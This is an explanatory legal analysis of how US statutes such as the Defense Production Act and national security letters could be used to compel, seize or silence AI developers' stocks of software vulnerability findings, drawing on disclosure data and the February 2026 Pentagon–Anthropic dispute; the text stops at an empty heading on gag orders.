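# Legal powers the US government could use to compel, seize or classify privately held knowledge of software vulnerabilities

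## What a holder of vulnerability findings has, and what a government might demand

A software vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. Private companies and independent researchers look for such flaws, often in products made by others. A government may want to repair a flaw they find, use it against an adversary, or stop others from learning about it. US officials who wanted to compel a company to help with any of this would have to rely mostly on powers that Congress wrote for other subjects, such as war production, patents, atomic weapons and exports.

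The question has become more important because AI models now find thousands of software flaws, and the companies that run the models hold the results.

### Vulnerabilities, findings and exploits

On its public disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists a flaw in Rocket.Chat, a workplace messaging program, that let a person bypass the login and gain administrator rights. That flaw is the vulnerability. The finding is the record somebody makes of it, and the holder is the company or person who has the record. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company's records contain the project's name, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, a technical description, steps to reproduce the flaw, severity ratings and a digital fingerprint of the proof of concept, which is a file or program that demonstrates the flaw. A proof of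 concept may only crash the program. An exploit goes further and is code or instructions that make use of the vulnerability. Only some findings come with an exploit.

Security researchers usually handle a finding by coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of the software first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. For example, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for flaws the company reports before January 1, 2027. For later reports, the company aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out, if that is sooner. A maker close to a fix can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to seven days. Once a patch exists, the company generally waits another 30 days before publishing full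 technical details.

That last wait exists because a patch does not protect users until they install it, and in the meantime the same record is about as useful to an attacker as to a defender. An engineer repairing the fault and an intruder using it to break in both need its location and the steps to reproduce it. A working exploit saves them both the same work. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, saying that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer", who can check it at once.

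A defender wants the software's maker to learn of a flaw as soon as possible, while an agency that hopes to use the flaw to break into a foreign network needs the maker not to know, because the finding becomes less useful as users install the fix. An agency that wants a finding for attack will therefore probably also want its holder to keep it secret.

### How AI developers came to hold findings in bulk

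AI models have only recently begun to find vulnerabilities in large numbers. In the spring of 2025 they were finding them in single and double digits, according to ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*. CyberGym is an academic benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Language models found under 20% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

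In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes it, put the company's most capable model in the hands of a small group of organizations. They use it to search their own and other critical software. Anthropic also ran its models over open-source software, whose code anyone may read, and by May it had scanned more than 1,000 such projects. Volunteers or small teams, known as maintainers, look after many of these projects, and they receive the reports. Anthropic publishes running totals for this open-source work:

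| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Reports among these that went out without the outside check | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
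| Reported findings that maintainers have patched | 629 |

On May 22 the same dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, as Openwall (2026) recorded at the time. Patching has therefore sped up, but the number of unfixed flaws that maintainers know about has still roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The word "disclosed" also matters for the law. Openwall points out that Anthropic uses it to mean that it has told the maintainer, so the public may still not know about the vulnerability.

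Outside counts show fewer fixes. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, examines the ledger in which Anthropic logs the findings it has reported or plans to report. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down its 7,349 entries: 217 fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis comparing the figures of 217 and 629 fixes, explains that the larger includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the smaller includes only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is the better guide to how many flaws remain open.

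It is less certain how many of the open reports describe real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Poireault writes that of the 34 he had worked through by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of Anthropic's open-source scanner. Pogorelec reports that 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The testers' figures cover 48 projects and Stenberg's only one, but Anthropic supplied the testers' figures and had an interest in a favorable result. A holder's stock is likely to contain many serious flaws and many reports of little or no value, and nobody can tell them apart without checking them.

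VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that it could credit to Anthropic. This is some evidence against the more alarming claims about AI-found flaws, but the count leaves out the findings a government would want most, because those have no public catalogue entries.

Anthropic states that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs that they have not yet had the capacity to report to maintainers, since people still have to check and write up each one. For each of these that it plans to report, the company publishes only a date and a hash in a public ledger. The hash is a short string computed from the record of the finding. Anyone can later check it against the full text, but nobody can use it to reconstruct that text. An official reading the ledger can tell that Anthropic held a specific finding on a given day, but would have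 to get the record from the company to learn which product it concerns.

Anthropic is the best-documented holder, partly because it publishes a ledger, but there are others:

- OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reports 858 issues identified in 41 open-source projects, with 263 patches written and 143 accepted by maintainers. The company's Codex Security tool, SecurityWeek reported, scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and flagged nearly 800 critical vulnerabilities and more than 10,000 of high severity.
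- Google's security arm Mandiant runs an internal system of AI agents that has produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*.
- Smaller firms hold findings too. Schneier, in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the account of AISLE, whose AI system found all twelve of the flaws that OpenSSL announced in its January 2026 release.

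The public figures also leave out what Glasswing's partners find in their own products. KIberblick points out that a company such as Microsoft or Cisco can patch those flaws quietly, and they never enter Anthropic's records.

### An invented case

Federal agencies were reportedly "clamoring for access" to Anthropic's Mythos model within a month of its April debut (Bailey, 2026). *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* argues that the government's basic problem is that it lacks information the laboratories have. Companies already share some of that information by agreement. Tech Brew reported in May that the Pentagon was among Glasswing's members, and that Anthropic had loosened its confidentiality terms so that members could share findings with other companies and the public. The government can also ask for help through channels such as the voluntary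 AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Legal powers start to matter when a company refuses, or when the government wants it to do something it would never agree to.

Suppose a US AI company has no contract with the government. Its models have searched widely used software made by others, and it holds 1,000 findings of real, unpatched vulnerabilities. It has reported 600 to the maintainers and has not disclosed the other 400 to anyone. Twenty-five of the findings come with a working exploit. About 200 of the company's engineers, 30 of them foreign nationals, can open the files. A federal agency writes to the company with four demands, which the law treats differently.

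The agency wants **a copy** of all 1,000 records and the 25 exploits. The company would keep its own files and could still use them, but it would lose control over who else knows what is in them. Maintainers who accept private reports do so on the understanding that the reports stay private until there is a fix, and they might reasonably stop trusting a company that passed them on. Which legal power could apply depends largely on whether the law treats a finding as a business record, a piece of property, or a product the company supplies.

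**Keep silent.** The government could order the company to stop telling anyone about the flaws and to hide the fact that it had received an order. The company could then not report the remaining 400 flaws or publish anything on the 600 it has already reported. This would do most harm to people who use the code containing the 400, since nobody who could write a fix would learn that one was needed. Silence would work badly for the other 600, because their maintainers already know about them, are not parties to the order and can ship a patch at any time. It also can't stop a rival from finding the same flaws. AISLE, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, so at least three AI developers have been searching the same code. Such an order also raises the question of whether a finding counts as speech, which the First Amendment protects.

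**Keep it from certain people.** The agency lets the company keep using its findings but bars the 30 foreign engineers from seeing them. The company would have to work out who can open which file and reassign people mid-project. Open-source maintainers live all over the world, so a ban on showing findings to foreign nationals might also keep the company from reporting a flaw to the only person able to fix it.

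**Do new work.** The agency names a product and tells the company to run its model against it and hand over whatever it finds. The findings don't exist yet, so the company would have to supply computing power, staff time and judgement. It might also have to break its own rules. For example, Anthropic's disclosure policy covers open-source software and closed-source products that it has authorization to test, and a government might well name a closed-source product whose maker hasn't authorized testing.

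### What an agency needs before it can order anything

A federal agency needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to command a private company, even when national security would benefit. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without such authority. An official letter that cites no such authority is a request, and the company may refuse it, even if refusing has consequences.

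When an agency cites a legal power, what it can do depends largely on the wording of the statute. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records without going to a judge, but an engineer's notes on a flaw in somebody else's encryption library are not customer records, even if the company stores both on the same server. A Patent Office secrecy order forbids disclosure of what a patent application contains, so a company that never files an application is not subject to such an order.

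Congress gives most of these powers to particular officials, so an intelligence agency that wants a finding may have to persuade another department to act for it, under that department's rules and for purposes the statute allows.

The powers also differ in when a court can review an order. Some require a judge's approval before the company has to do anything. Others take effect at once and leave the company to sue afterwards, when the agency may already have a copy of the findings and a court can do little about what its staff have learned. An order to keep the findings secret does the most harm to the users and makers of the flawed software, who cannot challenge an order they have never heard of. The company is then the only likely challenger, and it may not think a lawsuit against the government is worth the cost.

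## Orders to supply or report under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the President could direct private industry for national defense. Agencies still use it regularly, and in February 2026 the Secretary of Defense threatened to use it against Anthropic. The government could use two parts of the Act against someone who holds vulnerability findings. Title I lets it place orders that a company must accept and fill ahead of its other work, and Section 705, in Title VII, lets it demand information. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production but doesn't compel anyone, and the title that let the government requisition property has expired.

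### What Title I allows

Title I rests mainly on one sentence in the U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders*. It lets the President require companies to put contracts or orders he considers necessary for national defense ahead of their other contracts. To secure that priority, he may require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept such a contract. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks would serve national defense.

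Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that agencies routinely use the power to have their orders filled first, including for software and IT services. An agency that used it on an AI developer would get the same model as other customers, only sooner. The power to compel a company to accept an order matters more in the hypothetical case, because the company there has no government contract to prioritize.

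Allocation is the most far-reaching of these powers, and officials have rarely used it. The government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein draws on, has documented how little the power was used in between. It has covered services only since 1991, when Congress added the word, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2023). A judge asked to approve the allocation of a security team's work would have very little precedent to rely on.

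Everything in Title I depends on "national defense", which the Act defines broadly. The definition, as FindLaw reproduces it, includes military production, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose failure would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. An order meant to get flaws fixed in software that hospitals and power companies use would easily meet this definition. An order meant to give an intelligence agency access to a foreign network fits less well, because the definition lists military production but not military operations. The agency would have to argue that its hacking counts as homeland security or as an activity directly related to one of the listed programs. Judges would probably be reluctant to overrule a President on that, but the holder of the vulnerability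 would have an argument against the order.

### What a rated order looks like

The government calls an order under the priority power a rated order. The President has delegated the power over industrial resources to the Secretary of Commerce, and the Commerce Department lets certain other departments, including the Pentagon, rate orders for approved programs. An intelligence agency outside that arrangement would need one of those departments to place the order or the Commerce Department to authorize it.

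According to CustomsMobile's *Commerce and Foreign Trade*, a copy of the Commerce Department's rules from May 2025, a rated order must include a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use. "As soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date. A letter that omits these elements does not bind the company as a rated order.

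Orders are rated either DO or DX. A DO order takes priority over all unrated work, and a DX order also takes priority over DO orders. The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. For emergency preparedness, the agency can shorten this to as little as six hours if a hazard has already struck, or 12 if one is imminent. A large-scale attack using one of the 400 unreported flaws might well count as such a hazard.

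A buyer may not use a rated order to get more of an item than it needs, so the company in the invented case could fairly ask why the agency needs all 1,000 records. The rating also passes down the supply chain, so if the company had to buy extra computing power to fill the order, it would have to place a rated order with its cloud provider, which would then have to put that work first too.

### Whether a finding counts as a material or a service

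Commerce can rate orders only for industrial resources, which the Act defines as materials, services, and certain processes and equipment. These definitions don't mention software vulnerabilities, so an agency would have to fit knowledge of a vulnerability under one of the general terms.

The first part of the Act's definition of materials includes raw materials, components, products and items of supply. A vulnerability finding fits this list poorly unless somebody sells it. Brokers trade in exploits, and a working exploit packaged for a customer closely resembles a product. The invented company has never sold an exploit, so a record on its server is closer to an internal memo than to a product.

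The second part is more promising for the government. It adds "technical information or services ancillary to the use of" any of the things in the first part. Software is a product, and a finding is technical information about it. The definition does not require the information to come from the product's maker, so a record that an outsider wrote could count. The main obstacle is the phrase "ancillary to the use", which most naturally describes manuals, specifications and maintenance data that help somebody operate the product. A finding that tells a hospital which feature to switch off until a patch arrives does the same. Instructions for breaking into the program help somebody defeat it, so calling them ancillary to its use would be a stretch. The agency again has a stronger case if it wants the finding for defense.

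Services are easier to bring under the Act. The definition covers any effort needed for, or incidental to, a list of activities that ends with "other national defense programs and activities". Protecting critical infrastructure counts as national defense, so searching code for flaws to protect it would qualify. The list also includes the development or use of a "critical technology item", and the President can make something a critical technology by designating it. If he designated AI models, using one to look for flaws would be covered on both grounds.

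An existing record, though, is the result of an effort rather than an effort itself. Title I is therefore awkward for both things the agency wants. The existing files are not clearly a material or a service, and a new search is plainly a service but may not be one the company offers.

### Grounds for refusing a rated order

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) generally requires a company to accept every rated order it receives. The company may not charge more or set different terms than it does for comparable unrated orders. If it cannot deliver on the date in the order, it must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may reject an order outright on five grounds, which are the same in the 2025 text.

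| Ground for rejection | The invented company's position |
|---|---|
| The buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment | Useful only if the company has such terms, for example for a security scanning service |
| The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform | Good for findings it has never given a customer, though the agency would answer that it supplies reports to maintainers |
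| The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | Good for the 400 unreported findings, and lost to the extent that the company has sold findings in that time |
| The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself | No use, because the rule exempts the US government |
| Accepting would break another Commerce order under the Act or related statutes | Unlikely to apply |

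Under the text of the rule, the company could reject an order for its files on the second and third grounds, but those grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". The statute contains none of them. Commerce created them by regulation and kept the right to set them aside in a particular case. A rejection would therefore delay compliance and force the government to decide whether to insist on the order, but it may not be final.

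A company that refuses without a valid ground risks prosecution. The maximum penalty for willfully disobeying a Title I order is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI developer, but its executives will care about the prison term. The Attorney General can also ask a federal court for an injunction. Under the Act, the court shall grant it once the government shows a violation, and the government does not have to post a bond.

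### The information power in section 705

Section 705 has drawn less attention than Title I but may be more useful to an agency that mainly wants to know what a company has. The section, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the President obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means. He can require reports, order people to keep records, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Section 705 avoids the definitional problem with Title I because the government can ask about a finding even if it is not a material or a service.

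The government can use this power only to obtain information necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act, although the President decides what qualifies "in his discretion". In 2003 Congress added that this includes studies of how well US industry can support national defense. Such studies are routine. In November 2026, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on what holds back industrial 3D printing, Newsroom America reported. A survey asking AI developers how many unpatched flaws they hold, what kinds of software the flaws are in and how severe they are would be much the same.

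There are some procedural limits. The President has to issue regulations ensuring that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin it, and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company refuses a subpoena, the government has to seek a district court order, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order. If the agency wants documents brought to Washington, the company can keep the originals at its own office by supplying a certified copy or by agreeing with the government on what the records contain. The company might therefore get the agency to accept an agreed summary in place of the exploits, though nothing obliges the agency to do so. Willful refusal carries the same $10,000 fine and year in prison as under Title I.

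If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information it hands over, and a willful breach is a crime. But the President can lift the protection by determining that withholding the information would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". It is also unclear whether Commerce could pass a finding to another agency that wanted to use it. In 1953 Congress wrote a special rule for the records of the Office of Price Stabilization, a wartime price-control agency, that barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with a few exceptions. Congress deleted that paragraph in 1992, and the remaining text uses only the words "published or disclosed". "Disclosed" could be read to cover sharing within the government, but Congress's explicit mention of other agencies in the 1953 rule weighs against that reading. A holder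 concerned about where its exploits end up would want the answer in writing before delivering them.

### Reports from AI developers under Executive Order 14110

The government has already used this power on AI companies. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training activities, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harmful things. The administration relied on Title VII, as Rozenshtein notes, and never tried to order the companies to supply anything.

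Until federal testing guidance was ready, the 2023 order required AI developers to report the results of any tests they had run on discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The requirement was meant to show what the models could do, and did not call for a list of vulnerabilities. That distinction was clear enough in 2023, but it is much less clear now that developers test models on real software, because the results themselves contain the vulnerabilities the models found.

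In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The rule would have applied to companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations and to operators of very large computing clusters. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Section 705 did not change, so a later President could restore the reporting without new legislation.

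This episode makes it harder for a company resisting an order to argue that the Act has nothing to do with AI. But the company could point out that several Republicans attacked even a reporting duty as overreach, and that a demand to hand over working exploits goes well beyond anything Biden asked for.

### The February 2026 ultimatum

On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its technology.

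The dispute was over how the Pentagon could use Claude. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January Hegseth changed course with a strategy memorandum telling the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

Writing the day after the meeting, Rozenshtein assumed that Hegseth had Title I in mind. He noted that Hegseth might want the same model without the contractual restrictions, or might want Anthropic to retrain the model to remove the restrictions in its behavior as well. Whether the Act covers either demand depends largely on whether the government is asking for a product that the company already makes.

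Baker thinks the Act doesn't let the government force a company to accept a contract for something it doesn't ordinarily supply. Federal agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have taken the view that it does. Baker argues that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce rule that lets companies refuse orders for items they do not supply also supports Baker's view, as does the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress gives agencies vast powers in vague words.

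The statute lets the President impose a contract on anyone he finds "capable" of performing it. This is probably the government's best point, because the word covers more than existing suppliers. But the same clause lets him compel acceptance for the purpose of assuring priority over other contracts, which suggests that Congress had in mind moving one customer ahead of others waiting for similar work. Baker's reading fits the sentence as a whole better, but not by enough for a company to be confident of winning.

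Under either reading, lawyers must still decide what counts as new. The Pentagon could say that Claude without the usage policy is the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic could say that the policy is part of the product and that it offers nobody a version without the policy. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein leaned slightly toward the government on this demand, because the allocation power lets the President set conditions.

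An order to retrain a model would be harder for the Pentagon to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue the order, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a gap-filling procedural law, whereas the Defense Production Act explicitly authorizes compulsion. The Pentagon would have had a stronger legal argument than the FBI, but a judge might still have been reluctant to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

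None of this reached a court. Anthropic refused, and instead of issuing a Title I order, the Pentagon imposed a procurement penalty by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had already remarked that such a designation was hard to reconcile with the threat, since Hegseth was calling the company a danger to the supply chain while proposing to declare its product essential to national defense.

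The threat of an order may have been more effective than an order would have been. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want through consultation because a power is available, without ever invoking it. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time of the meeting, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Those agreements had other causes, and the Act doesn't explain all of them. Still, an executive considering a refusal faces a possible year in prison and a lawsuit with no clear precedent, which is a strong reason to agree to terms.

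Bullock expected that Anthropic, if it resisted a formal order, would most likely comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order. That makes sense for an order to provide access to a model, which the company can cut off if it wins, but much less for an order to hand over vulnerability findings, because the agency would keep what it had learned. A holder of findings would do better to reject a DO order in writing, on the grounds above, within the 15 working days allowed for a response, and sue before delivering anything.

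### Expiry, and the bill to change the Act

The Act is temporary. Congress has reauthorized its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and has let them lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress extended them to September 30, 2026.

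A stopgap funding law then extended the Act until the stopgap itself expires on December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* summary. The administration has kept using the Act. In October, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported a plan to spend the Act's funds on raising refinery output. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have extended the Act past December 11, so the authority behind an order issued today could expire by the end of next week with the order still outstanding.

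The Act allows prosecutions and lawsuits over events that happened before an authority lapsed. If a company unlawfully refused an order on December 10 and the authority then lapsed, the government could still prosecute the company on December 14.

The effect of a lapse on section 705 is less clear. The section gives the President the power to demand information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But a note under the section in the U.S. Code refers to the same termination clause that ends most of the Act. The two-year extension would mean very little if the section ended at the same time, so the better reading is probably that the President could still demand information during a lapse. A company that received such a demand would still have a respectable argument that the power had ended.

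Section 708 of Title VII, which has no expiry date, lets the government bring companies together in voluntary agreements and gives them a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under an approved agreement. AI developers could use one to pool their findings so that overworked maintainers don't get duplicate reports of the same flaw. The developers would have to open the agreement's records to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. The rules also require some public access to those records, with exceptions that include classified information and trade secrets.

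The House Financial Services Committee approved a rewrite of the Act, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, 2026. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, and if the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again. The bill would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The important change for holders of vulnerability findings is that the President could use Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

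This limit may not be tight in practice. President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious foreign cyber activity in 2015, and his successors have kept renewing it. Lawyers might argue over whether an emergency declared by an earlier President would satisfy the bill, but the current President could avoid the argument by declaring a new one. Congress has also shown little interest in ending emergencies.

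The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing an information demand from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still small for a large company. It would stop the President from using that power to collect sensitive personal information, which might protect the names of security researchers or maintainers but not the technical record. It would also create a dashboard listing everything agencies do under the Act, making it harder to keep an order to a single company quiet. The Congressional Research Service lists no change that would settle whether the government can order a product the company has never made.

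### The four demands

An agency that wants a copy of all 1,000 records should start with section 705. A survey of how many findings the company holds, in which products and how severe, is the kind of industrial study Congress had in mind in 2003, and the company would have little chance of resisting it. A list naming each flawed product and the location of each flaw is a bigger demand, but an agency could defend it as part of planning to protect critical infrastructure. The company should contest demands for the 25 exploits and the steps to reproduce each flaw, because an agency can assess an industry's capabilities without receiving the means to break into a hospital's systems. An agency that wants the exploits in order to use them is acquiring a tool, but section 705 is a power to gather information for administering the Act.

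Title I would be a worse way to get the files, because they may not be a material or a service and the company has never sold them. The lack of past sales would also make it hard to apply the rule against charging the government more than other customers, since there would be no comparable order to check the price against.

Section 707 would give the company some protection if a maintainer sued it for handing over a private report. A person who complies with an order under the Act is not liable for resulting damages or penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

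The Act is poorly suited to compelling silence. Nothing in section 705 or the rules on rated orders forbids a company to say that it has received an order, and the confidentiality duty binds the people who receive the information. An allocation order may seem more useful. Under the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, current to July 2026, Commerce can issue a directive requiring a company to refrain from certain actions, such as using selected materials. An inventive lawyer might draft one telling the company to supply its findings only to the government.

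The other rules would make allocation orders hard to use for vulnerabilities. Commerce may use these orders only when there is too little of something to meet defense needs through priority orders, or when priority orders would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. Copying a file does not use it up, so there is no shortage in any ordinary sense. Secrecy is a condition of the information, not a quantity that Commerce can ration, though the government could argue that a flaw nobody else knows about is scarce because it loses value with every person who learns of it. Allocation orders must also treat suppliers equitably, which would be difficult if Commerce silenced one AI developer while its competitors searched the same code.

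Even if Commerce got past that, it would have to write a plan first, assess the effect on the civilian market, and give the order start and end dates. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, it would also need a written finding, approved by the President, that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The Congressional Research Service treats this finding as a condition on all of Title I, but the U.S. Code requires it only for control of the civilian market. A ban on telling maintainers about flaws in widely used software would arguably count as such control.

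The Act's ban on hoarding is even less useful to the agency. It forbids people to accumulate designated scarce materials beyond their reasonable needs, and the President must publish each designation in the Federal Register. In principle, he could designate vulnerability findings and accuse the company of hoarding the 400 it has not reported. But that would push the company to get rid of them, most obviously by reporting them to the maintainers, which an agency seeking secrecy would want to prevent.

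The Act also gives an agency little help in keeping the 30 foreign engineers away from the files. The priority and allocation powers do not address nationality, and the priority power expressly excludes employment contracts. A directive barring certain staff from using a material would have to meet the same shortage test as the order for silence. Export controls deal with foreign nationals directly, so an agency would turn to them first.

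Whether the government could demand new work depends on what the company already sells. If it sells a security scanning service, the government can place a rated order for that service, which takes priority over other customers' orders, and the company could not object that this is a new product. It could still insist on its regular terms, which commonly require the customer to own the code or have permission to test it. An agency that ordered a scan of someone else's closed-source product would be asking the company to drop that requirement, and the dispute would then resemble the one over Claude's usage policy. Commerce's allocation rules help the company a little, because they forbid it to impose terms different from those it had before the order, which seems to imply that the old terms still apply. The government would answer that the statute lets the President set conditions and that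 a regulation can't remove that power.

If the company sells no such service, it can refuse the order as one for a service it does not perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise. The case would then depend on the disagreement between Baker and the agencies, with the facts leaning somewhat toward the government. The company has done this work for its own purposes 1,000 times, so it can hardly deny that it is capable. It could more truthfully argue that searching a product it chose, to get it fixed, is a different service from searching one the government chose, to keep the results. If the model refuses to write exploits and the agency wants that changed as well, the agency would be demanding retraining, where the government's case is weakest. The order most likely to survive a challenge would require the company to run the scanner it already sells, on software the agency has permission to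 test, before it serves anyone else.

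## National security letters, subpoenas and warrants, and the gag orders attached to them

Investigators who want a company's documents usually send a subpoena or ask a judge for a search warrant rather than start with the Defense Production Act. In spying and terrorism cases, they can also issue a national security letter or apply to a special intelligence court. Agencies use these tools routinely, so the law on them is much more settled than the law on the Act's rated orders. But nearly all these tools depend on an investigation into a crime or a foreign target, and finding flaws in other people's software doesn't make a company a criminal or a foreign target.

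### What a national security letter can obtain

*National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (Doyle, 2014) compares the power to issue these letters without a judge's approval to the power to issue administrative subpoenas. Five statutes authorize the letters, each for particular records.

| Statute | Who receives the letter | What the government can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2709 | Phone, internet and other communication providers | A customer's name, address, length of service and call billing records |
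| 12 U.S.C. 3414 | Banks and other financial institutions | A customer's financial records |
| 15 U.S.C. 1681u | Credit reporting agencies | A person's name, addresses, employers and the institutions where they have accounts |
| 15 U.S.C. 1681v | Credit reporting agencies | Full credit reports, in terrorism investigations only |
| 50 U.S.C. 3162 | Mainly banks and credit reporting agencies | Financial, credit and travel records of government employees with access to classified information, mostly to investigate leaks |

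If an AI developer receives a national security letter, it will most likely be under section 2709. The U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* requires the FBI to name a specific person, entity, phone number or account, and a senior official to certify that the records are relevant to an investigation to protect against international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities. Until 2001 the FBI needed specific facts linking the customer to a foreign power. Relevance is now enough, so the FBI can request the records of people it does not suspect of anything.

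The section's wording leaves some doubt about whether the FBI can request email logs and similar data. One subsection requires providers to hand over "electronic communication transactional records", but the subsection on what the FBI may request lists only the items in the table. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in 2008 that the FBI is limited to the shorter list. Even on the broader reading, these records would show that two accounts exchanged a message but would not include the message itself.

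It is also unclear whether an AI developer counts as a communication provider. Federal law defines an electronic communication service as one that lets users send or receive electronic communications. A company that hosts customer accounts and shared workspaces probably qualifies, though it could argue that a customer typing to a model is not communicating with anyone.

Suppose the FBI believes a foreign intelligence service opened an account with the company in the invented case and used its model to look for flaws. One letter to the company could produce the name and address on the account, and another to a bank could produce the customer's payment history. Several agencies may ask a bank for such records, but the U.S. Code requires the bank to comply only when the FBI asks. The customer's prompts and the flaws the model found for that customer are contents, which the FBI cannot get with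 a letter. The 1,000 findings from the company's own searches are not customer records.

If counterintelligence agents thought a foreign service was trying to steal the findings, they could still use a national security letter to request the call records of the company's engineers from a phone company. Those records would show which maintainers the engineers had been calling, and so which projects probably had serious flaws.

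The FBI issued 8,865 national security letters in 2025, containing 29,203 requests, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. That was 18 percent fewer than the 10,854 letters issued in 2024, and the count had stayed near 11,000 for the two years before, as ODNI reported earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), about half of the 2025 requests (14,004) sought information on people who are not US persons, 7,519 concerned 1,962 US persons, and the other 7,680 asked only for subscriber details.

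### The gag order

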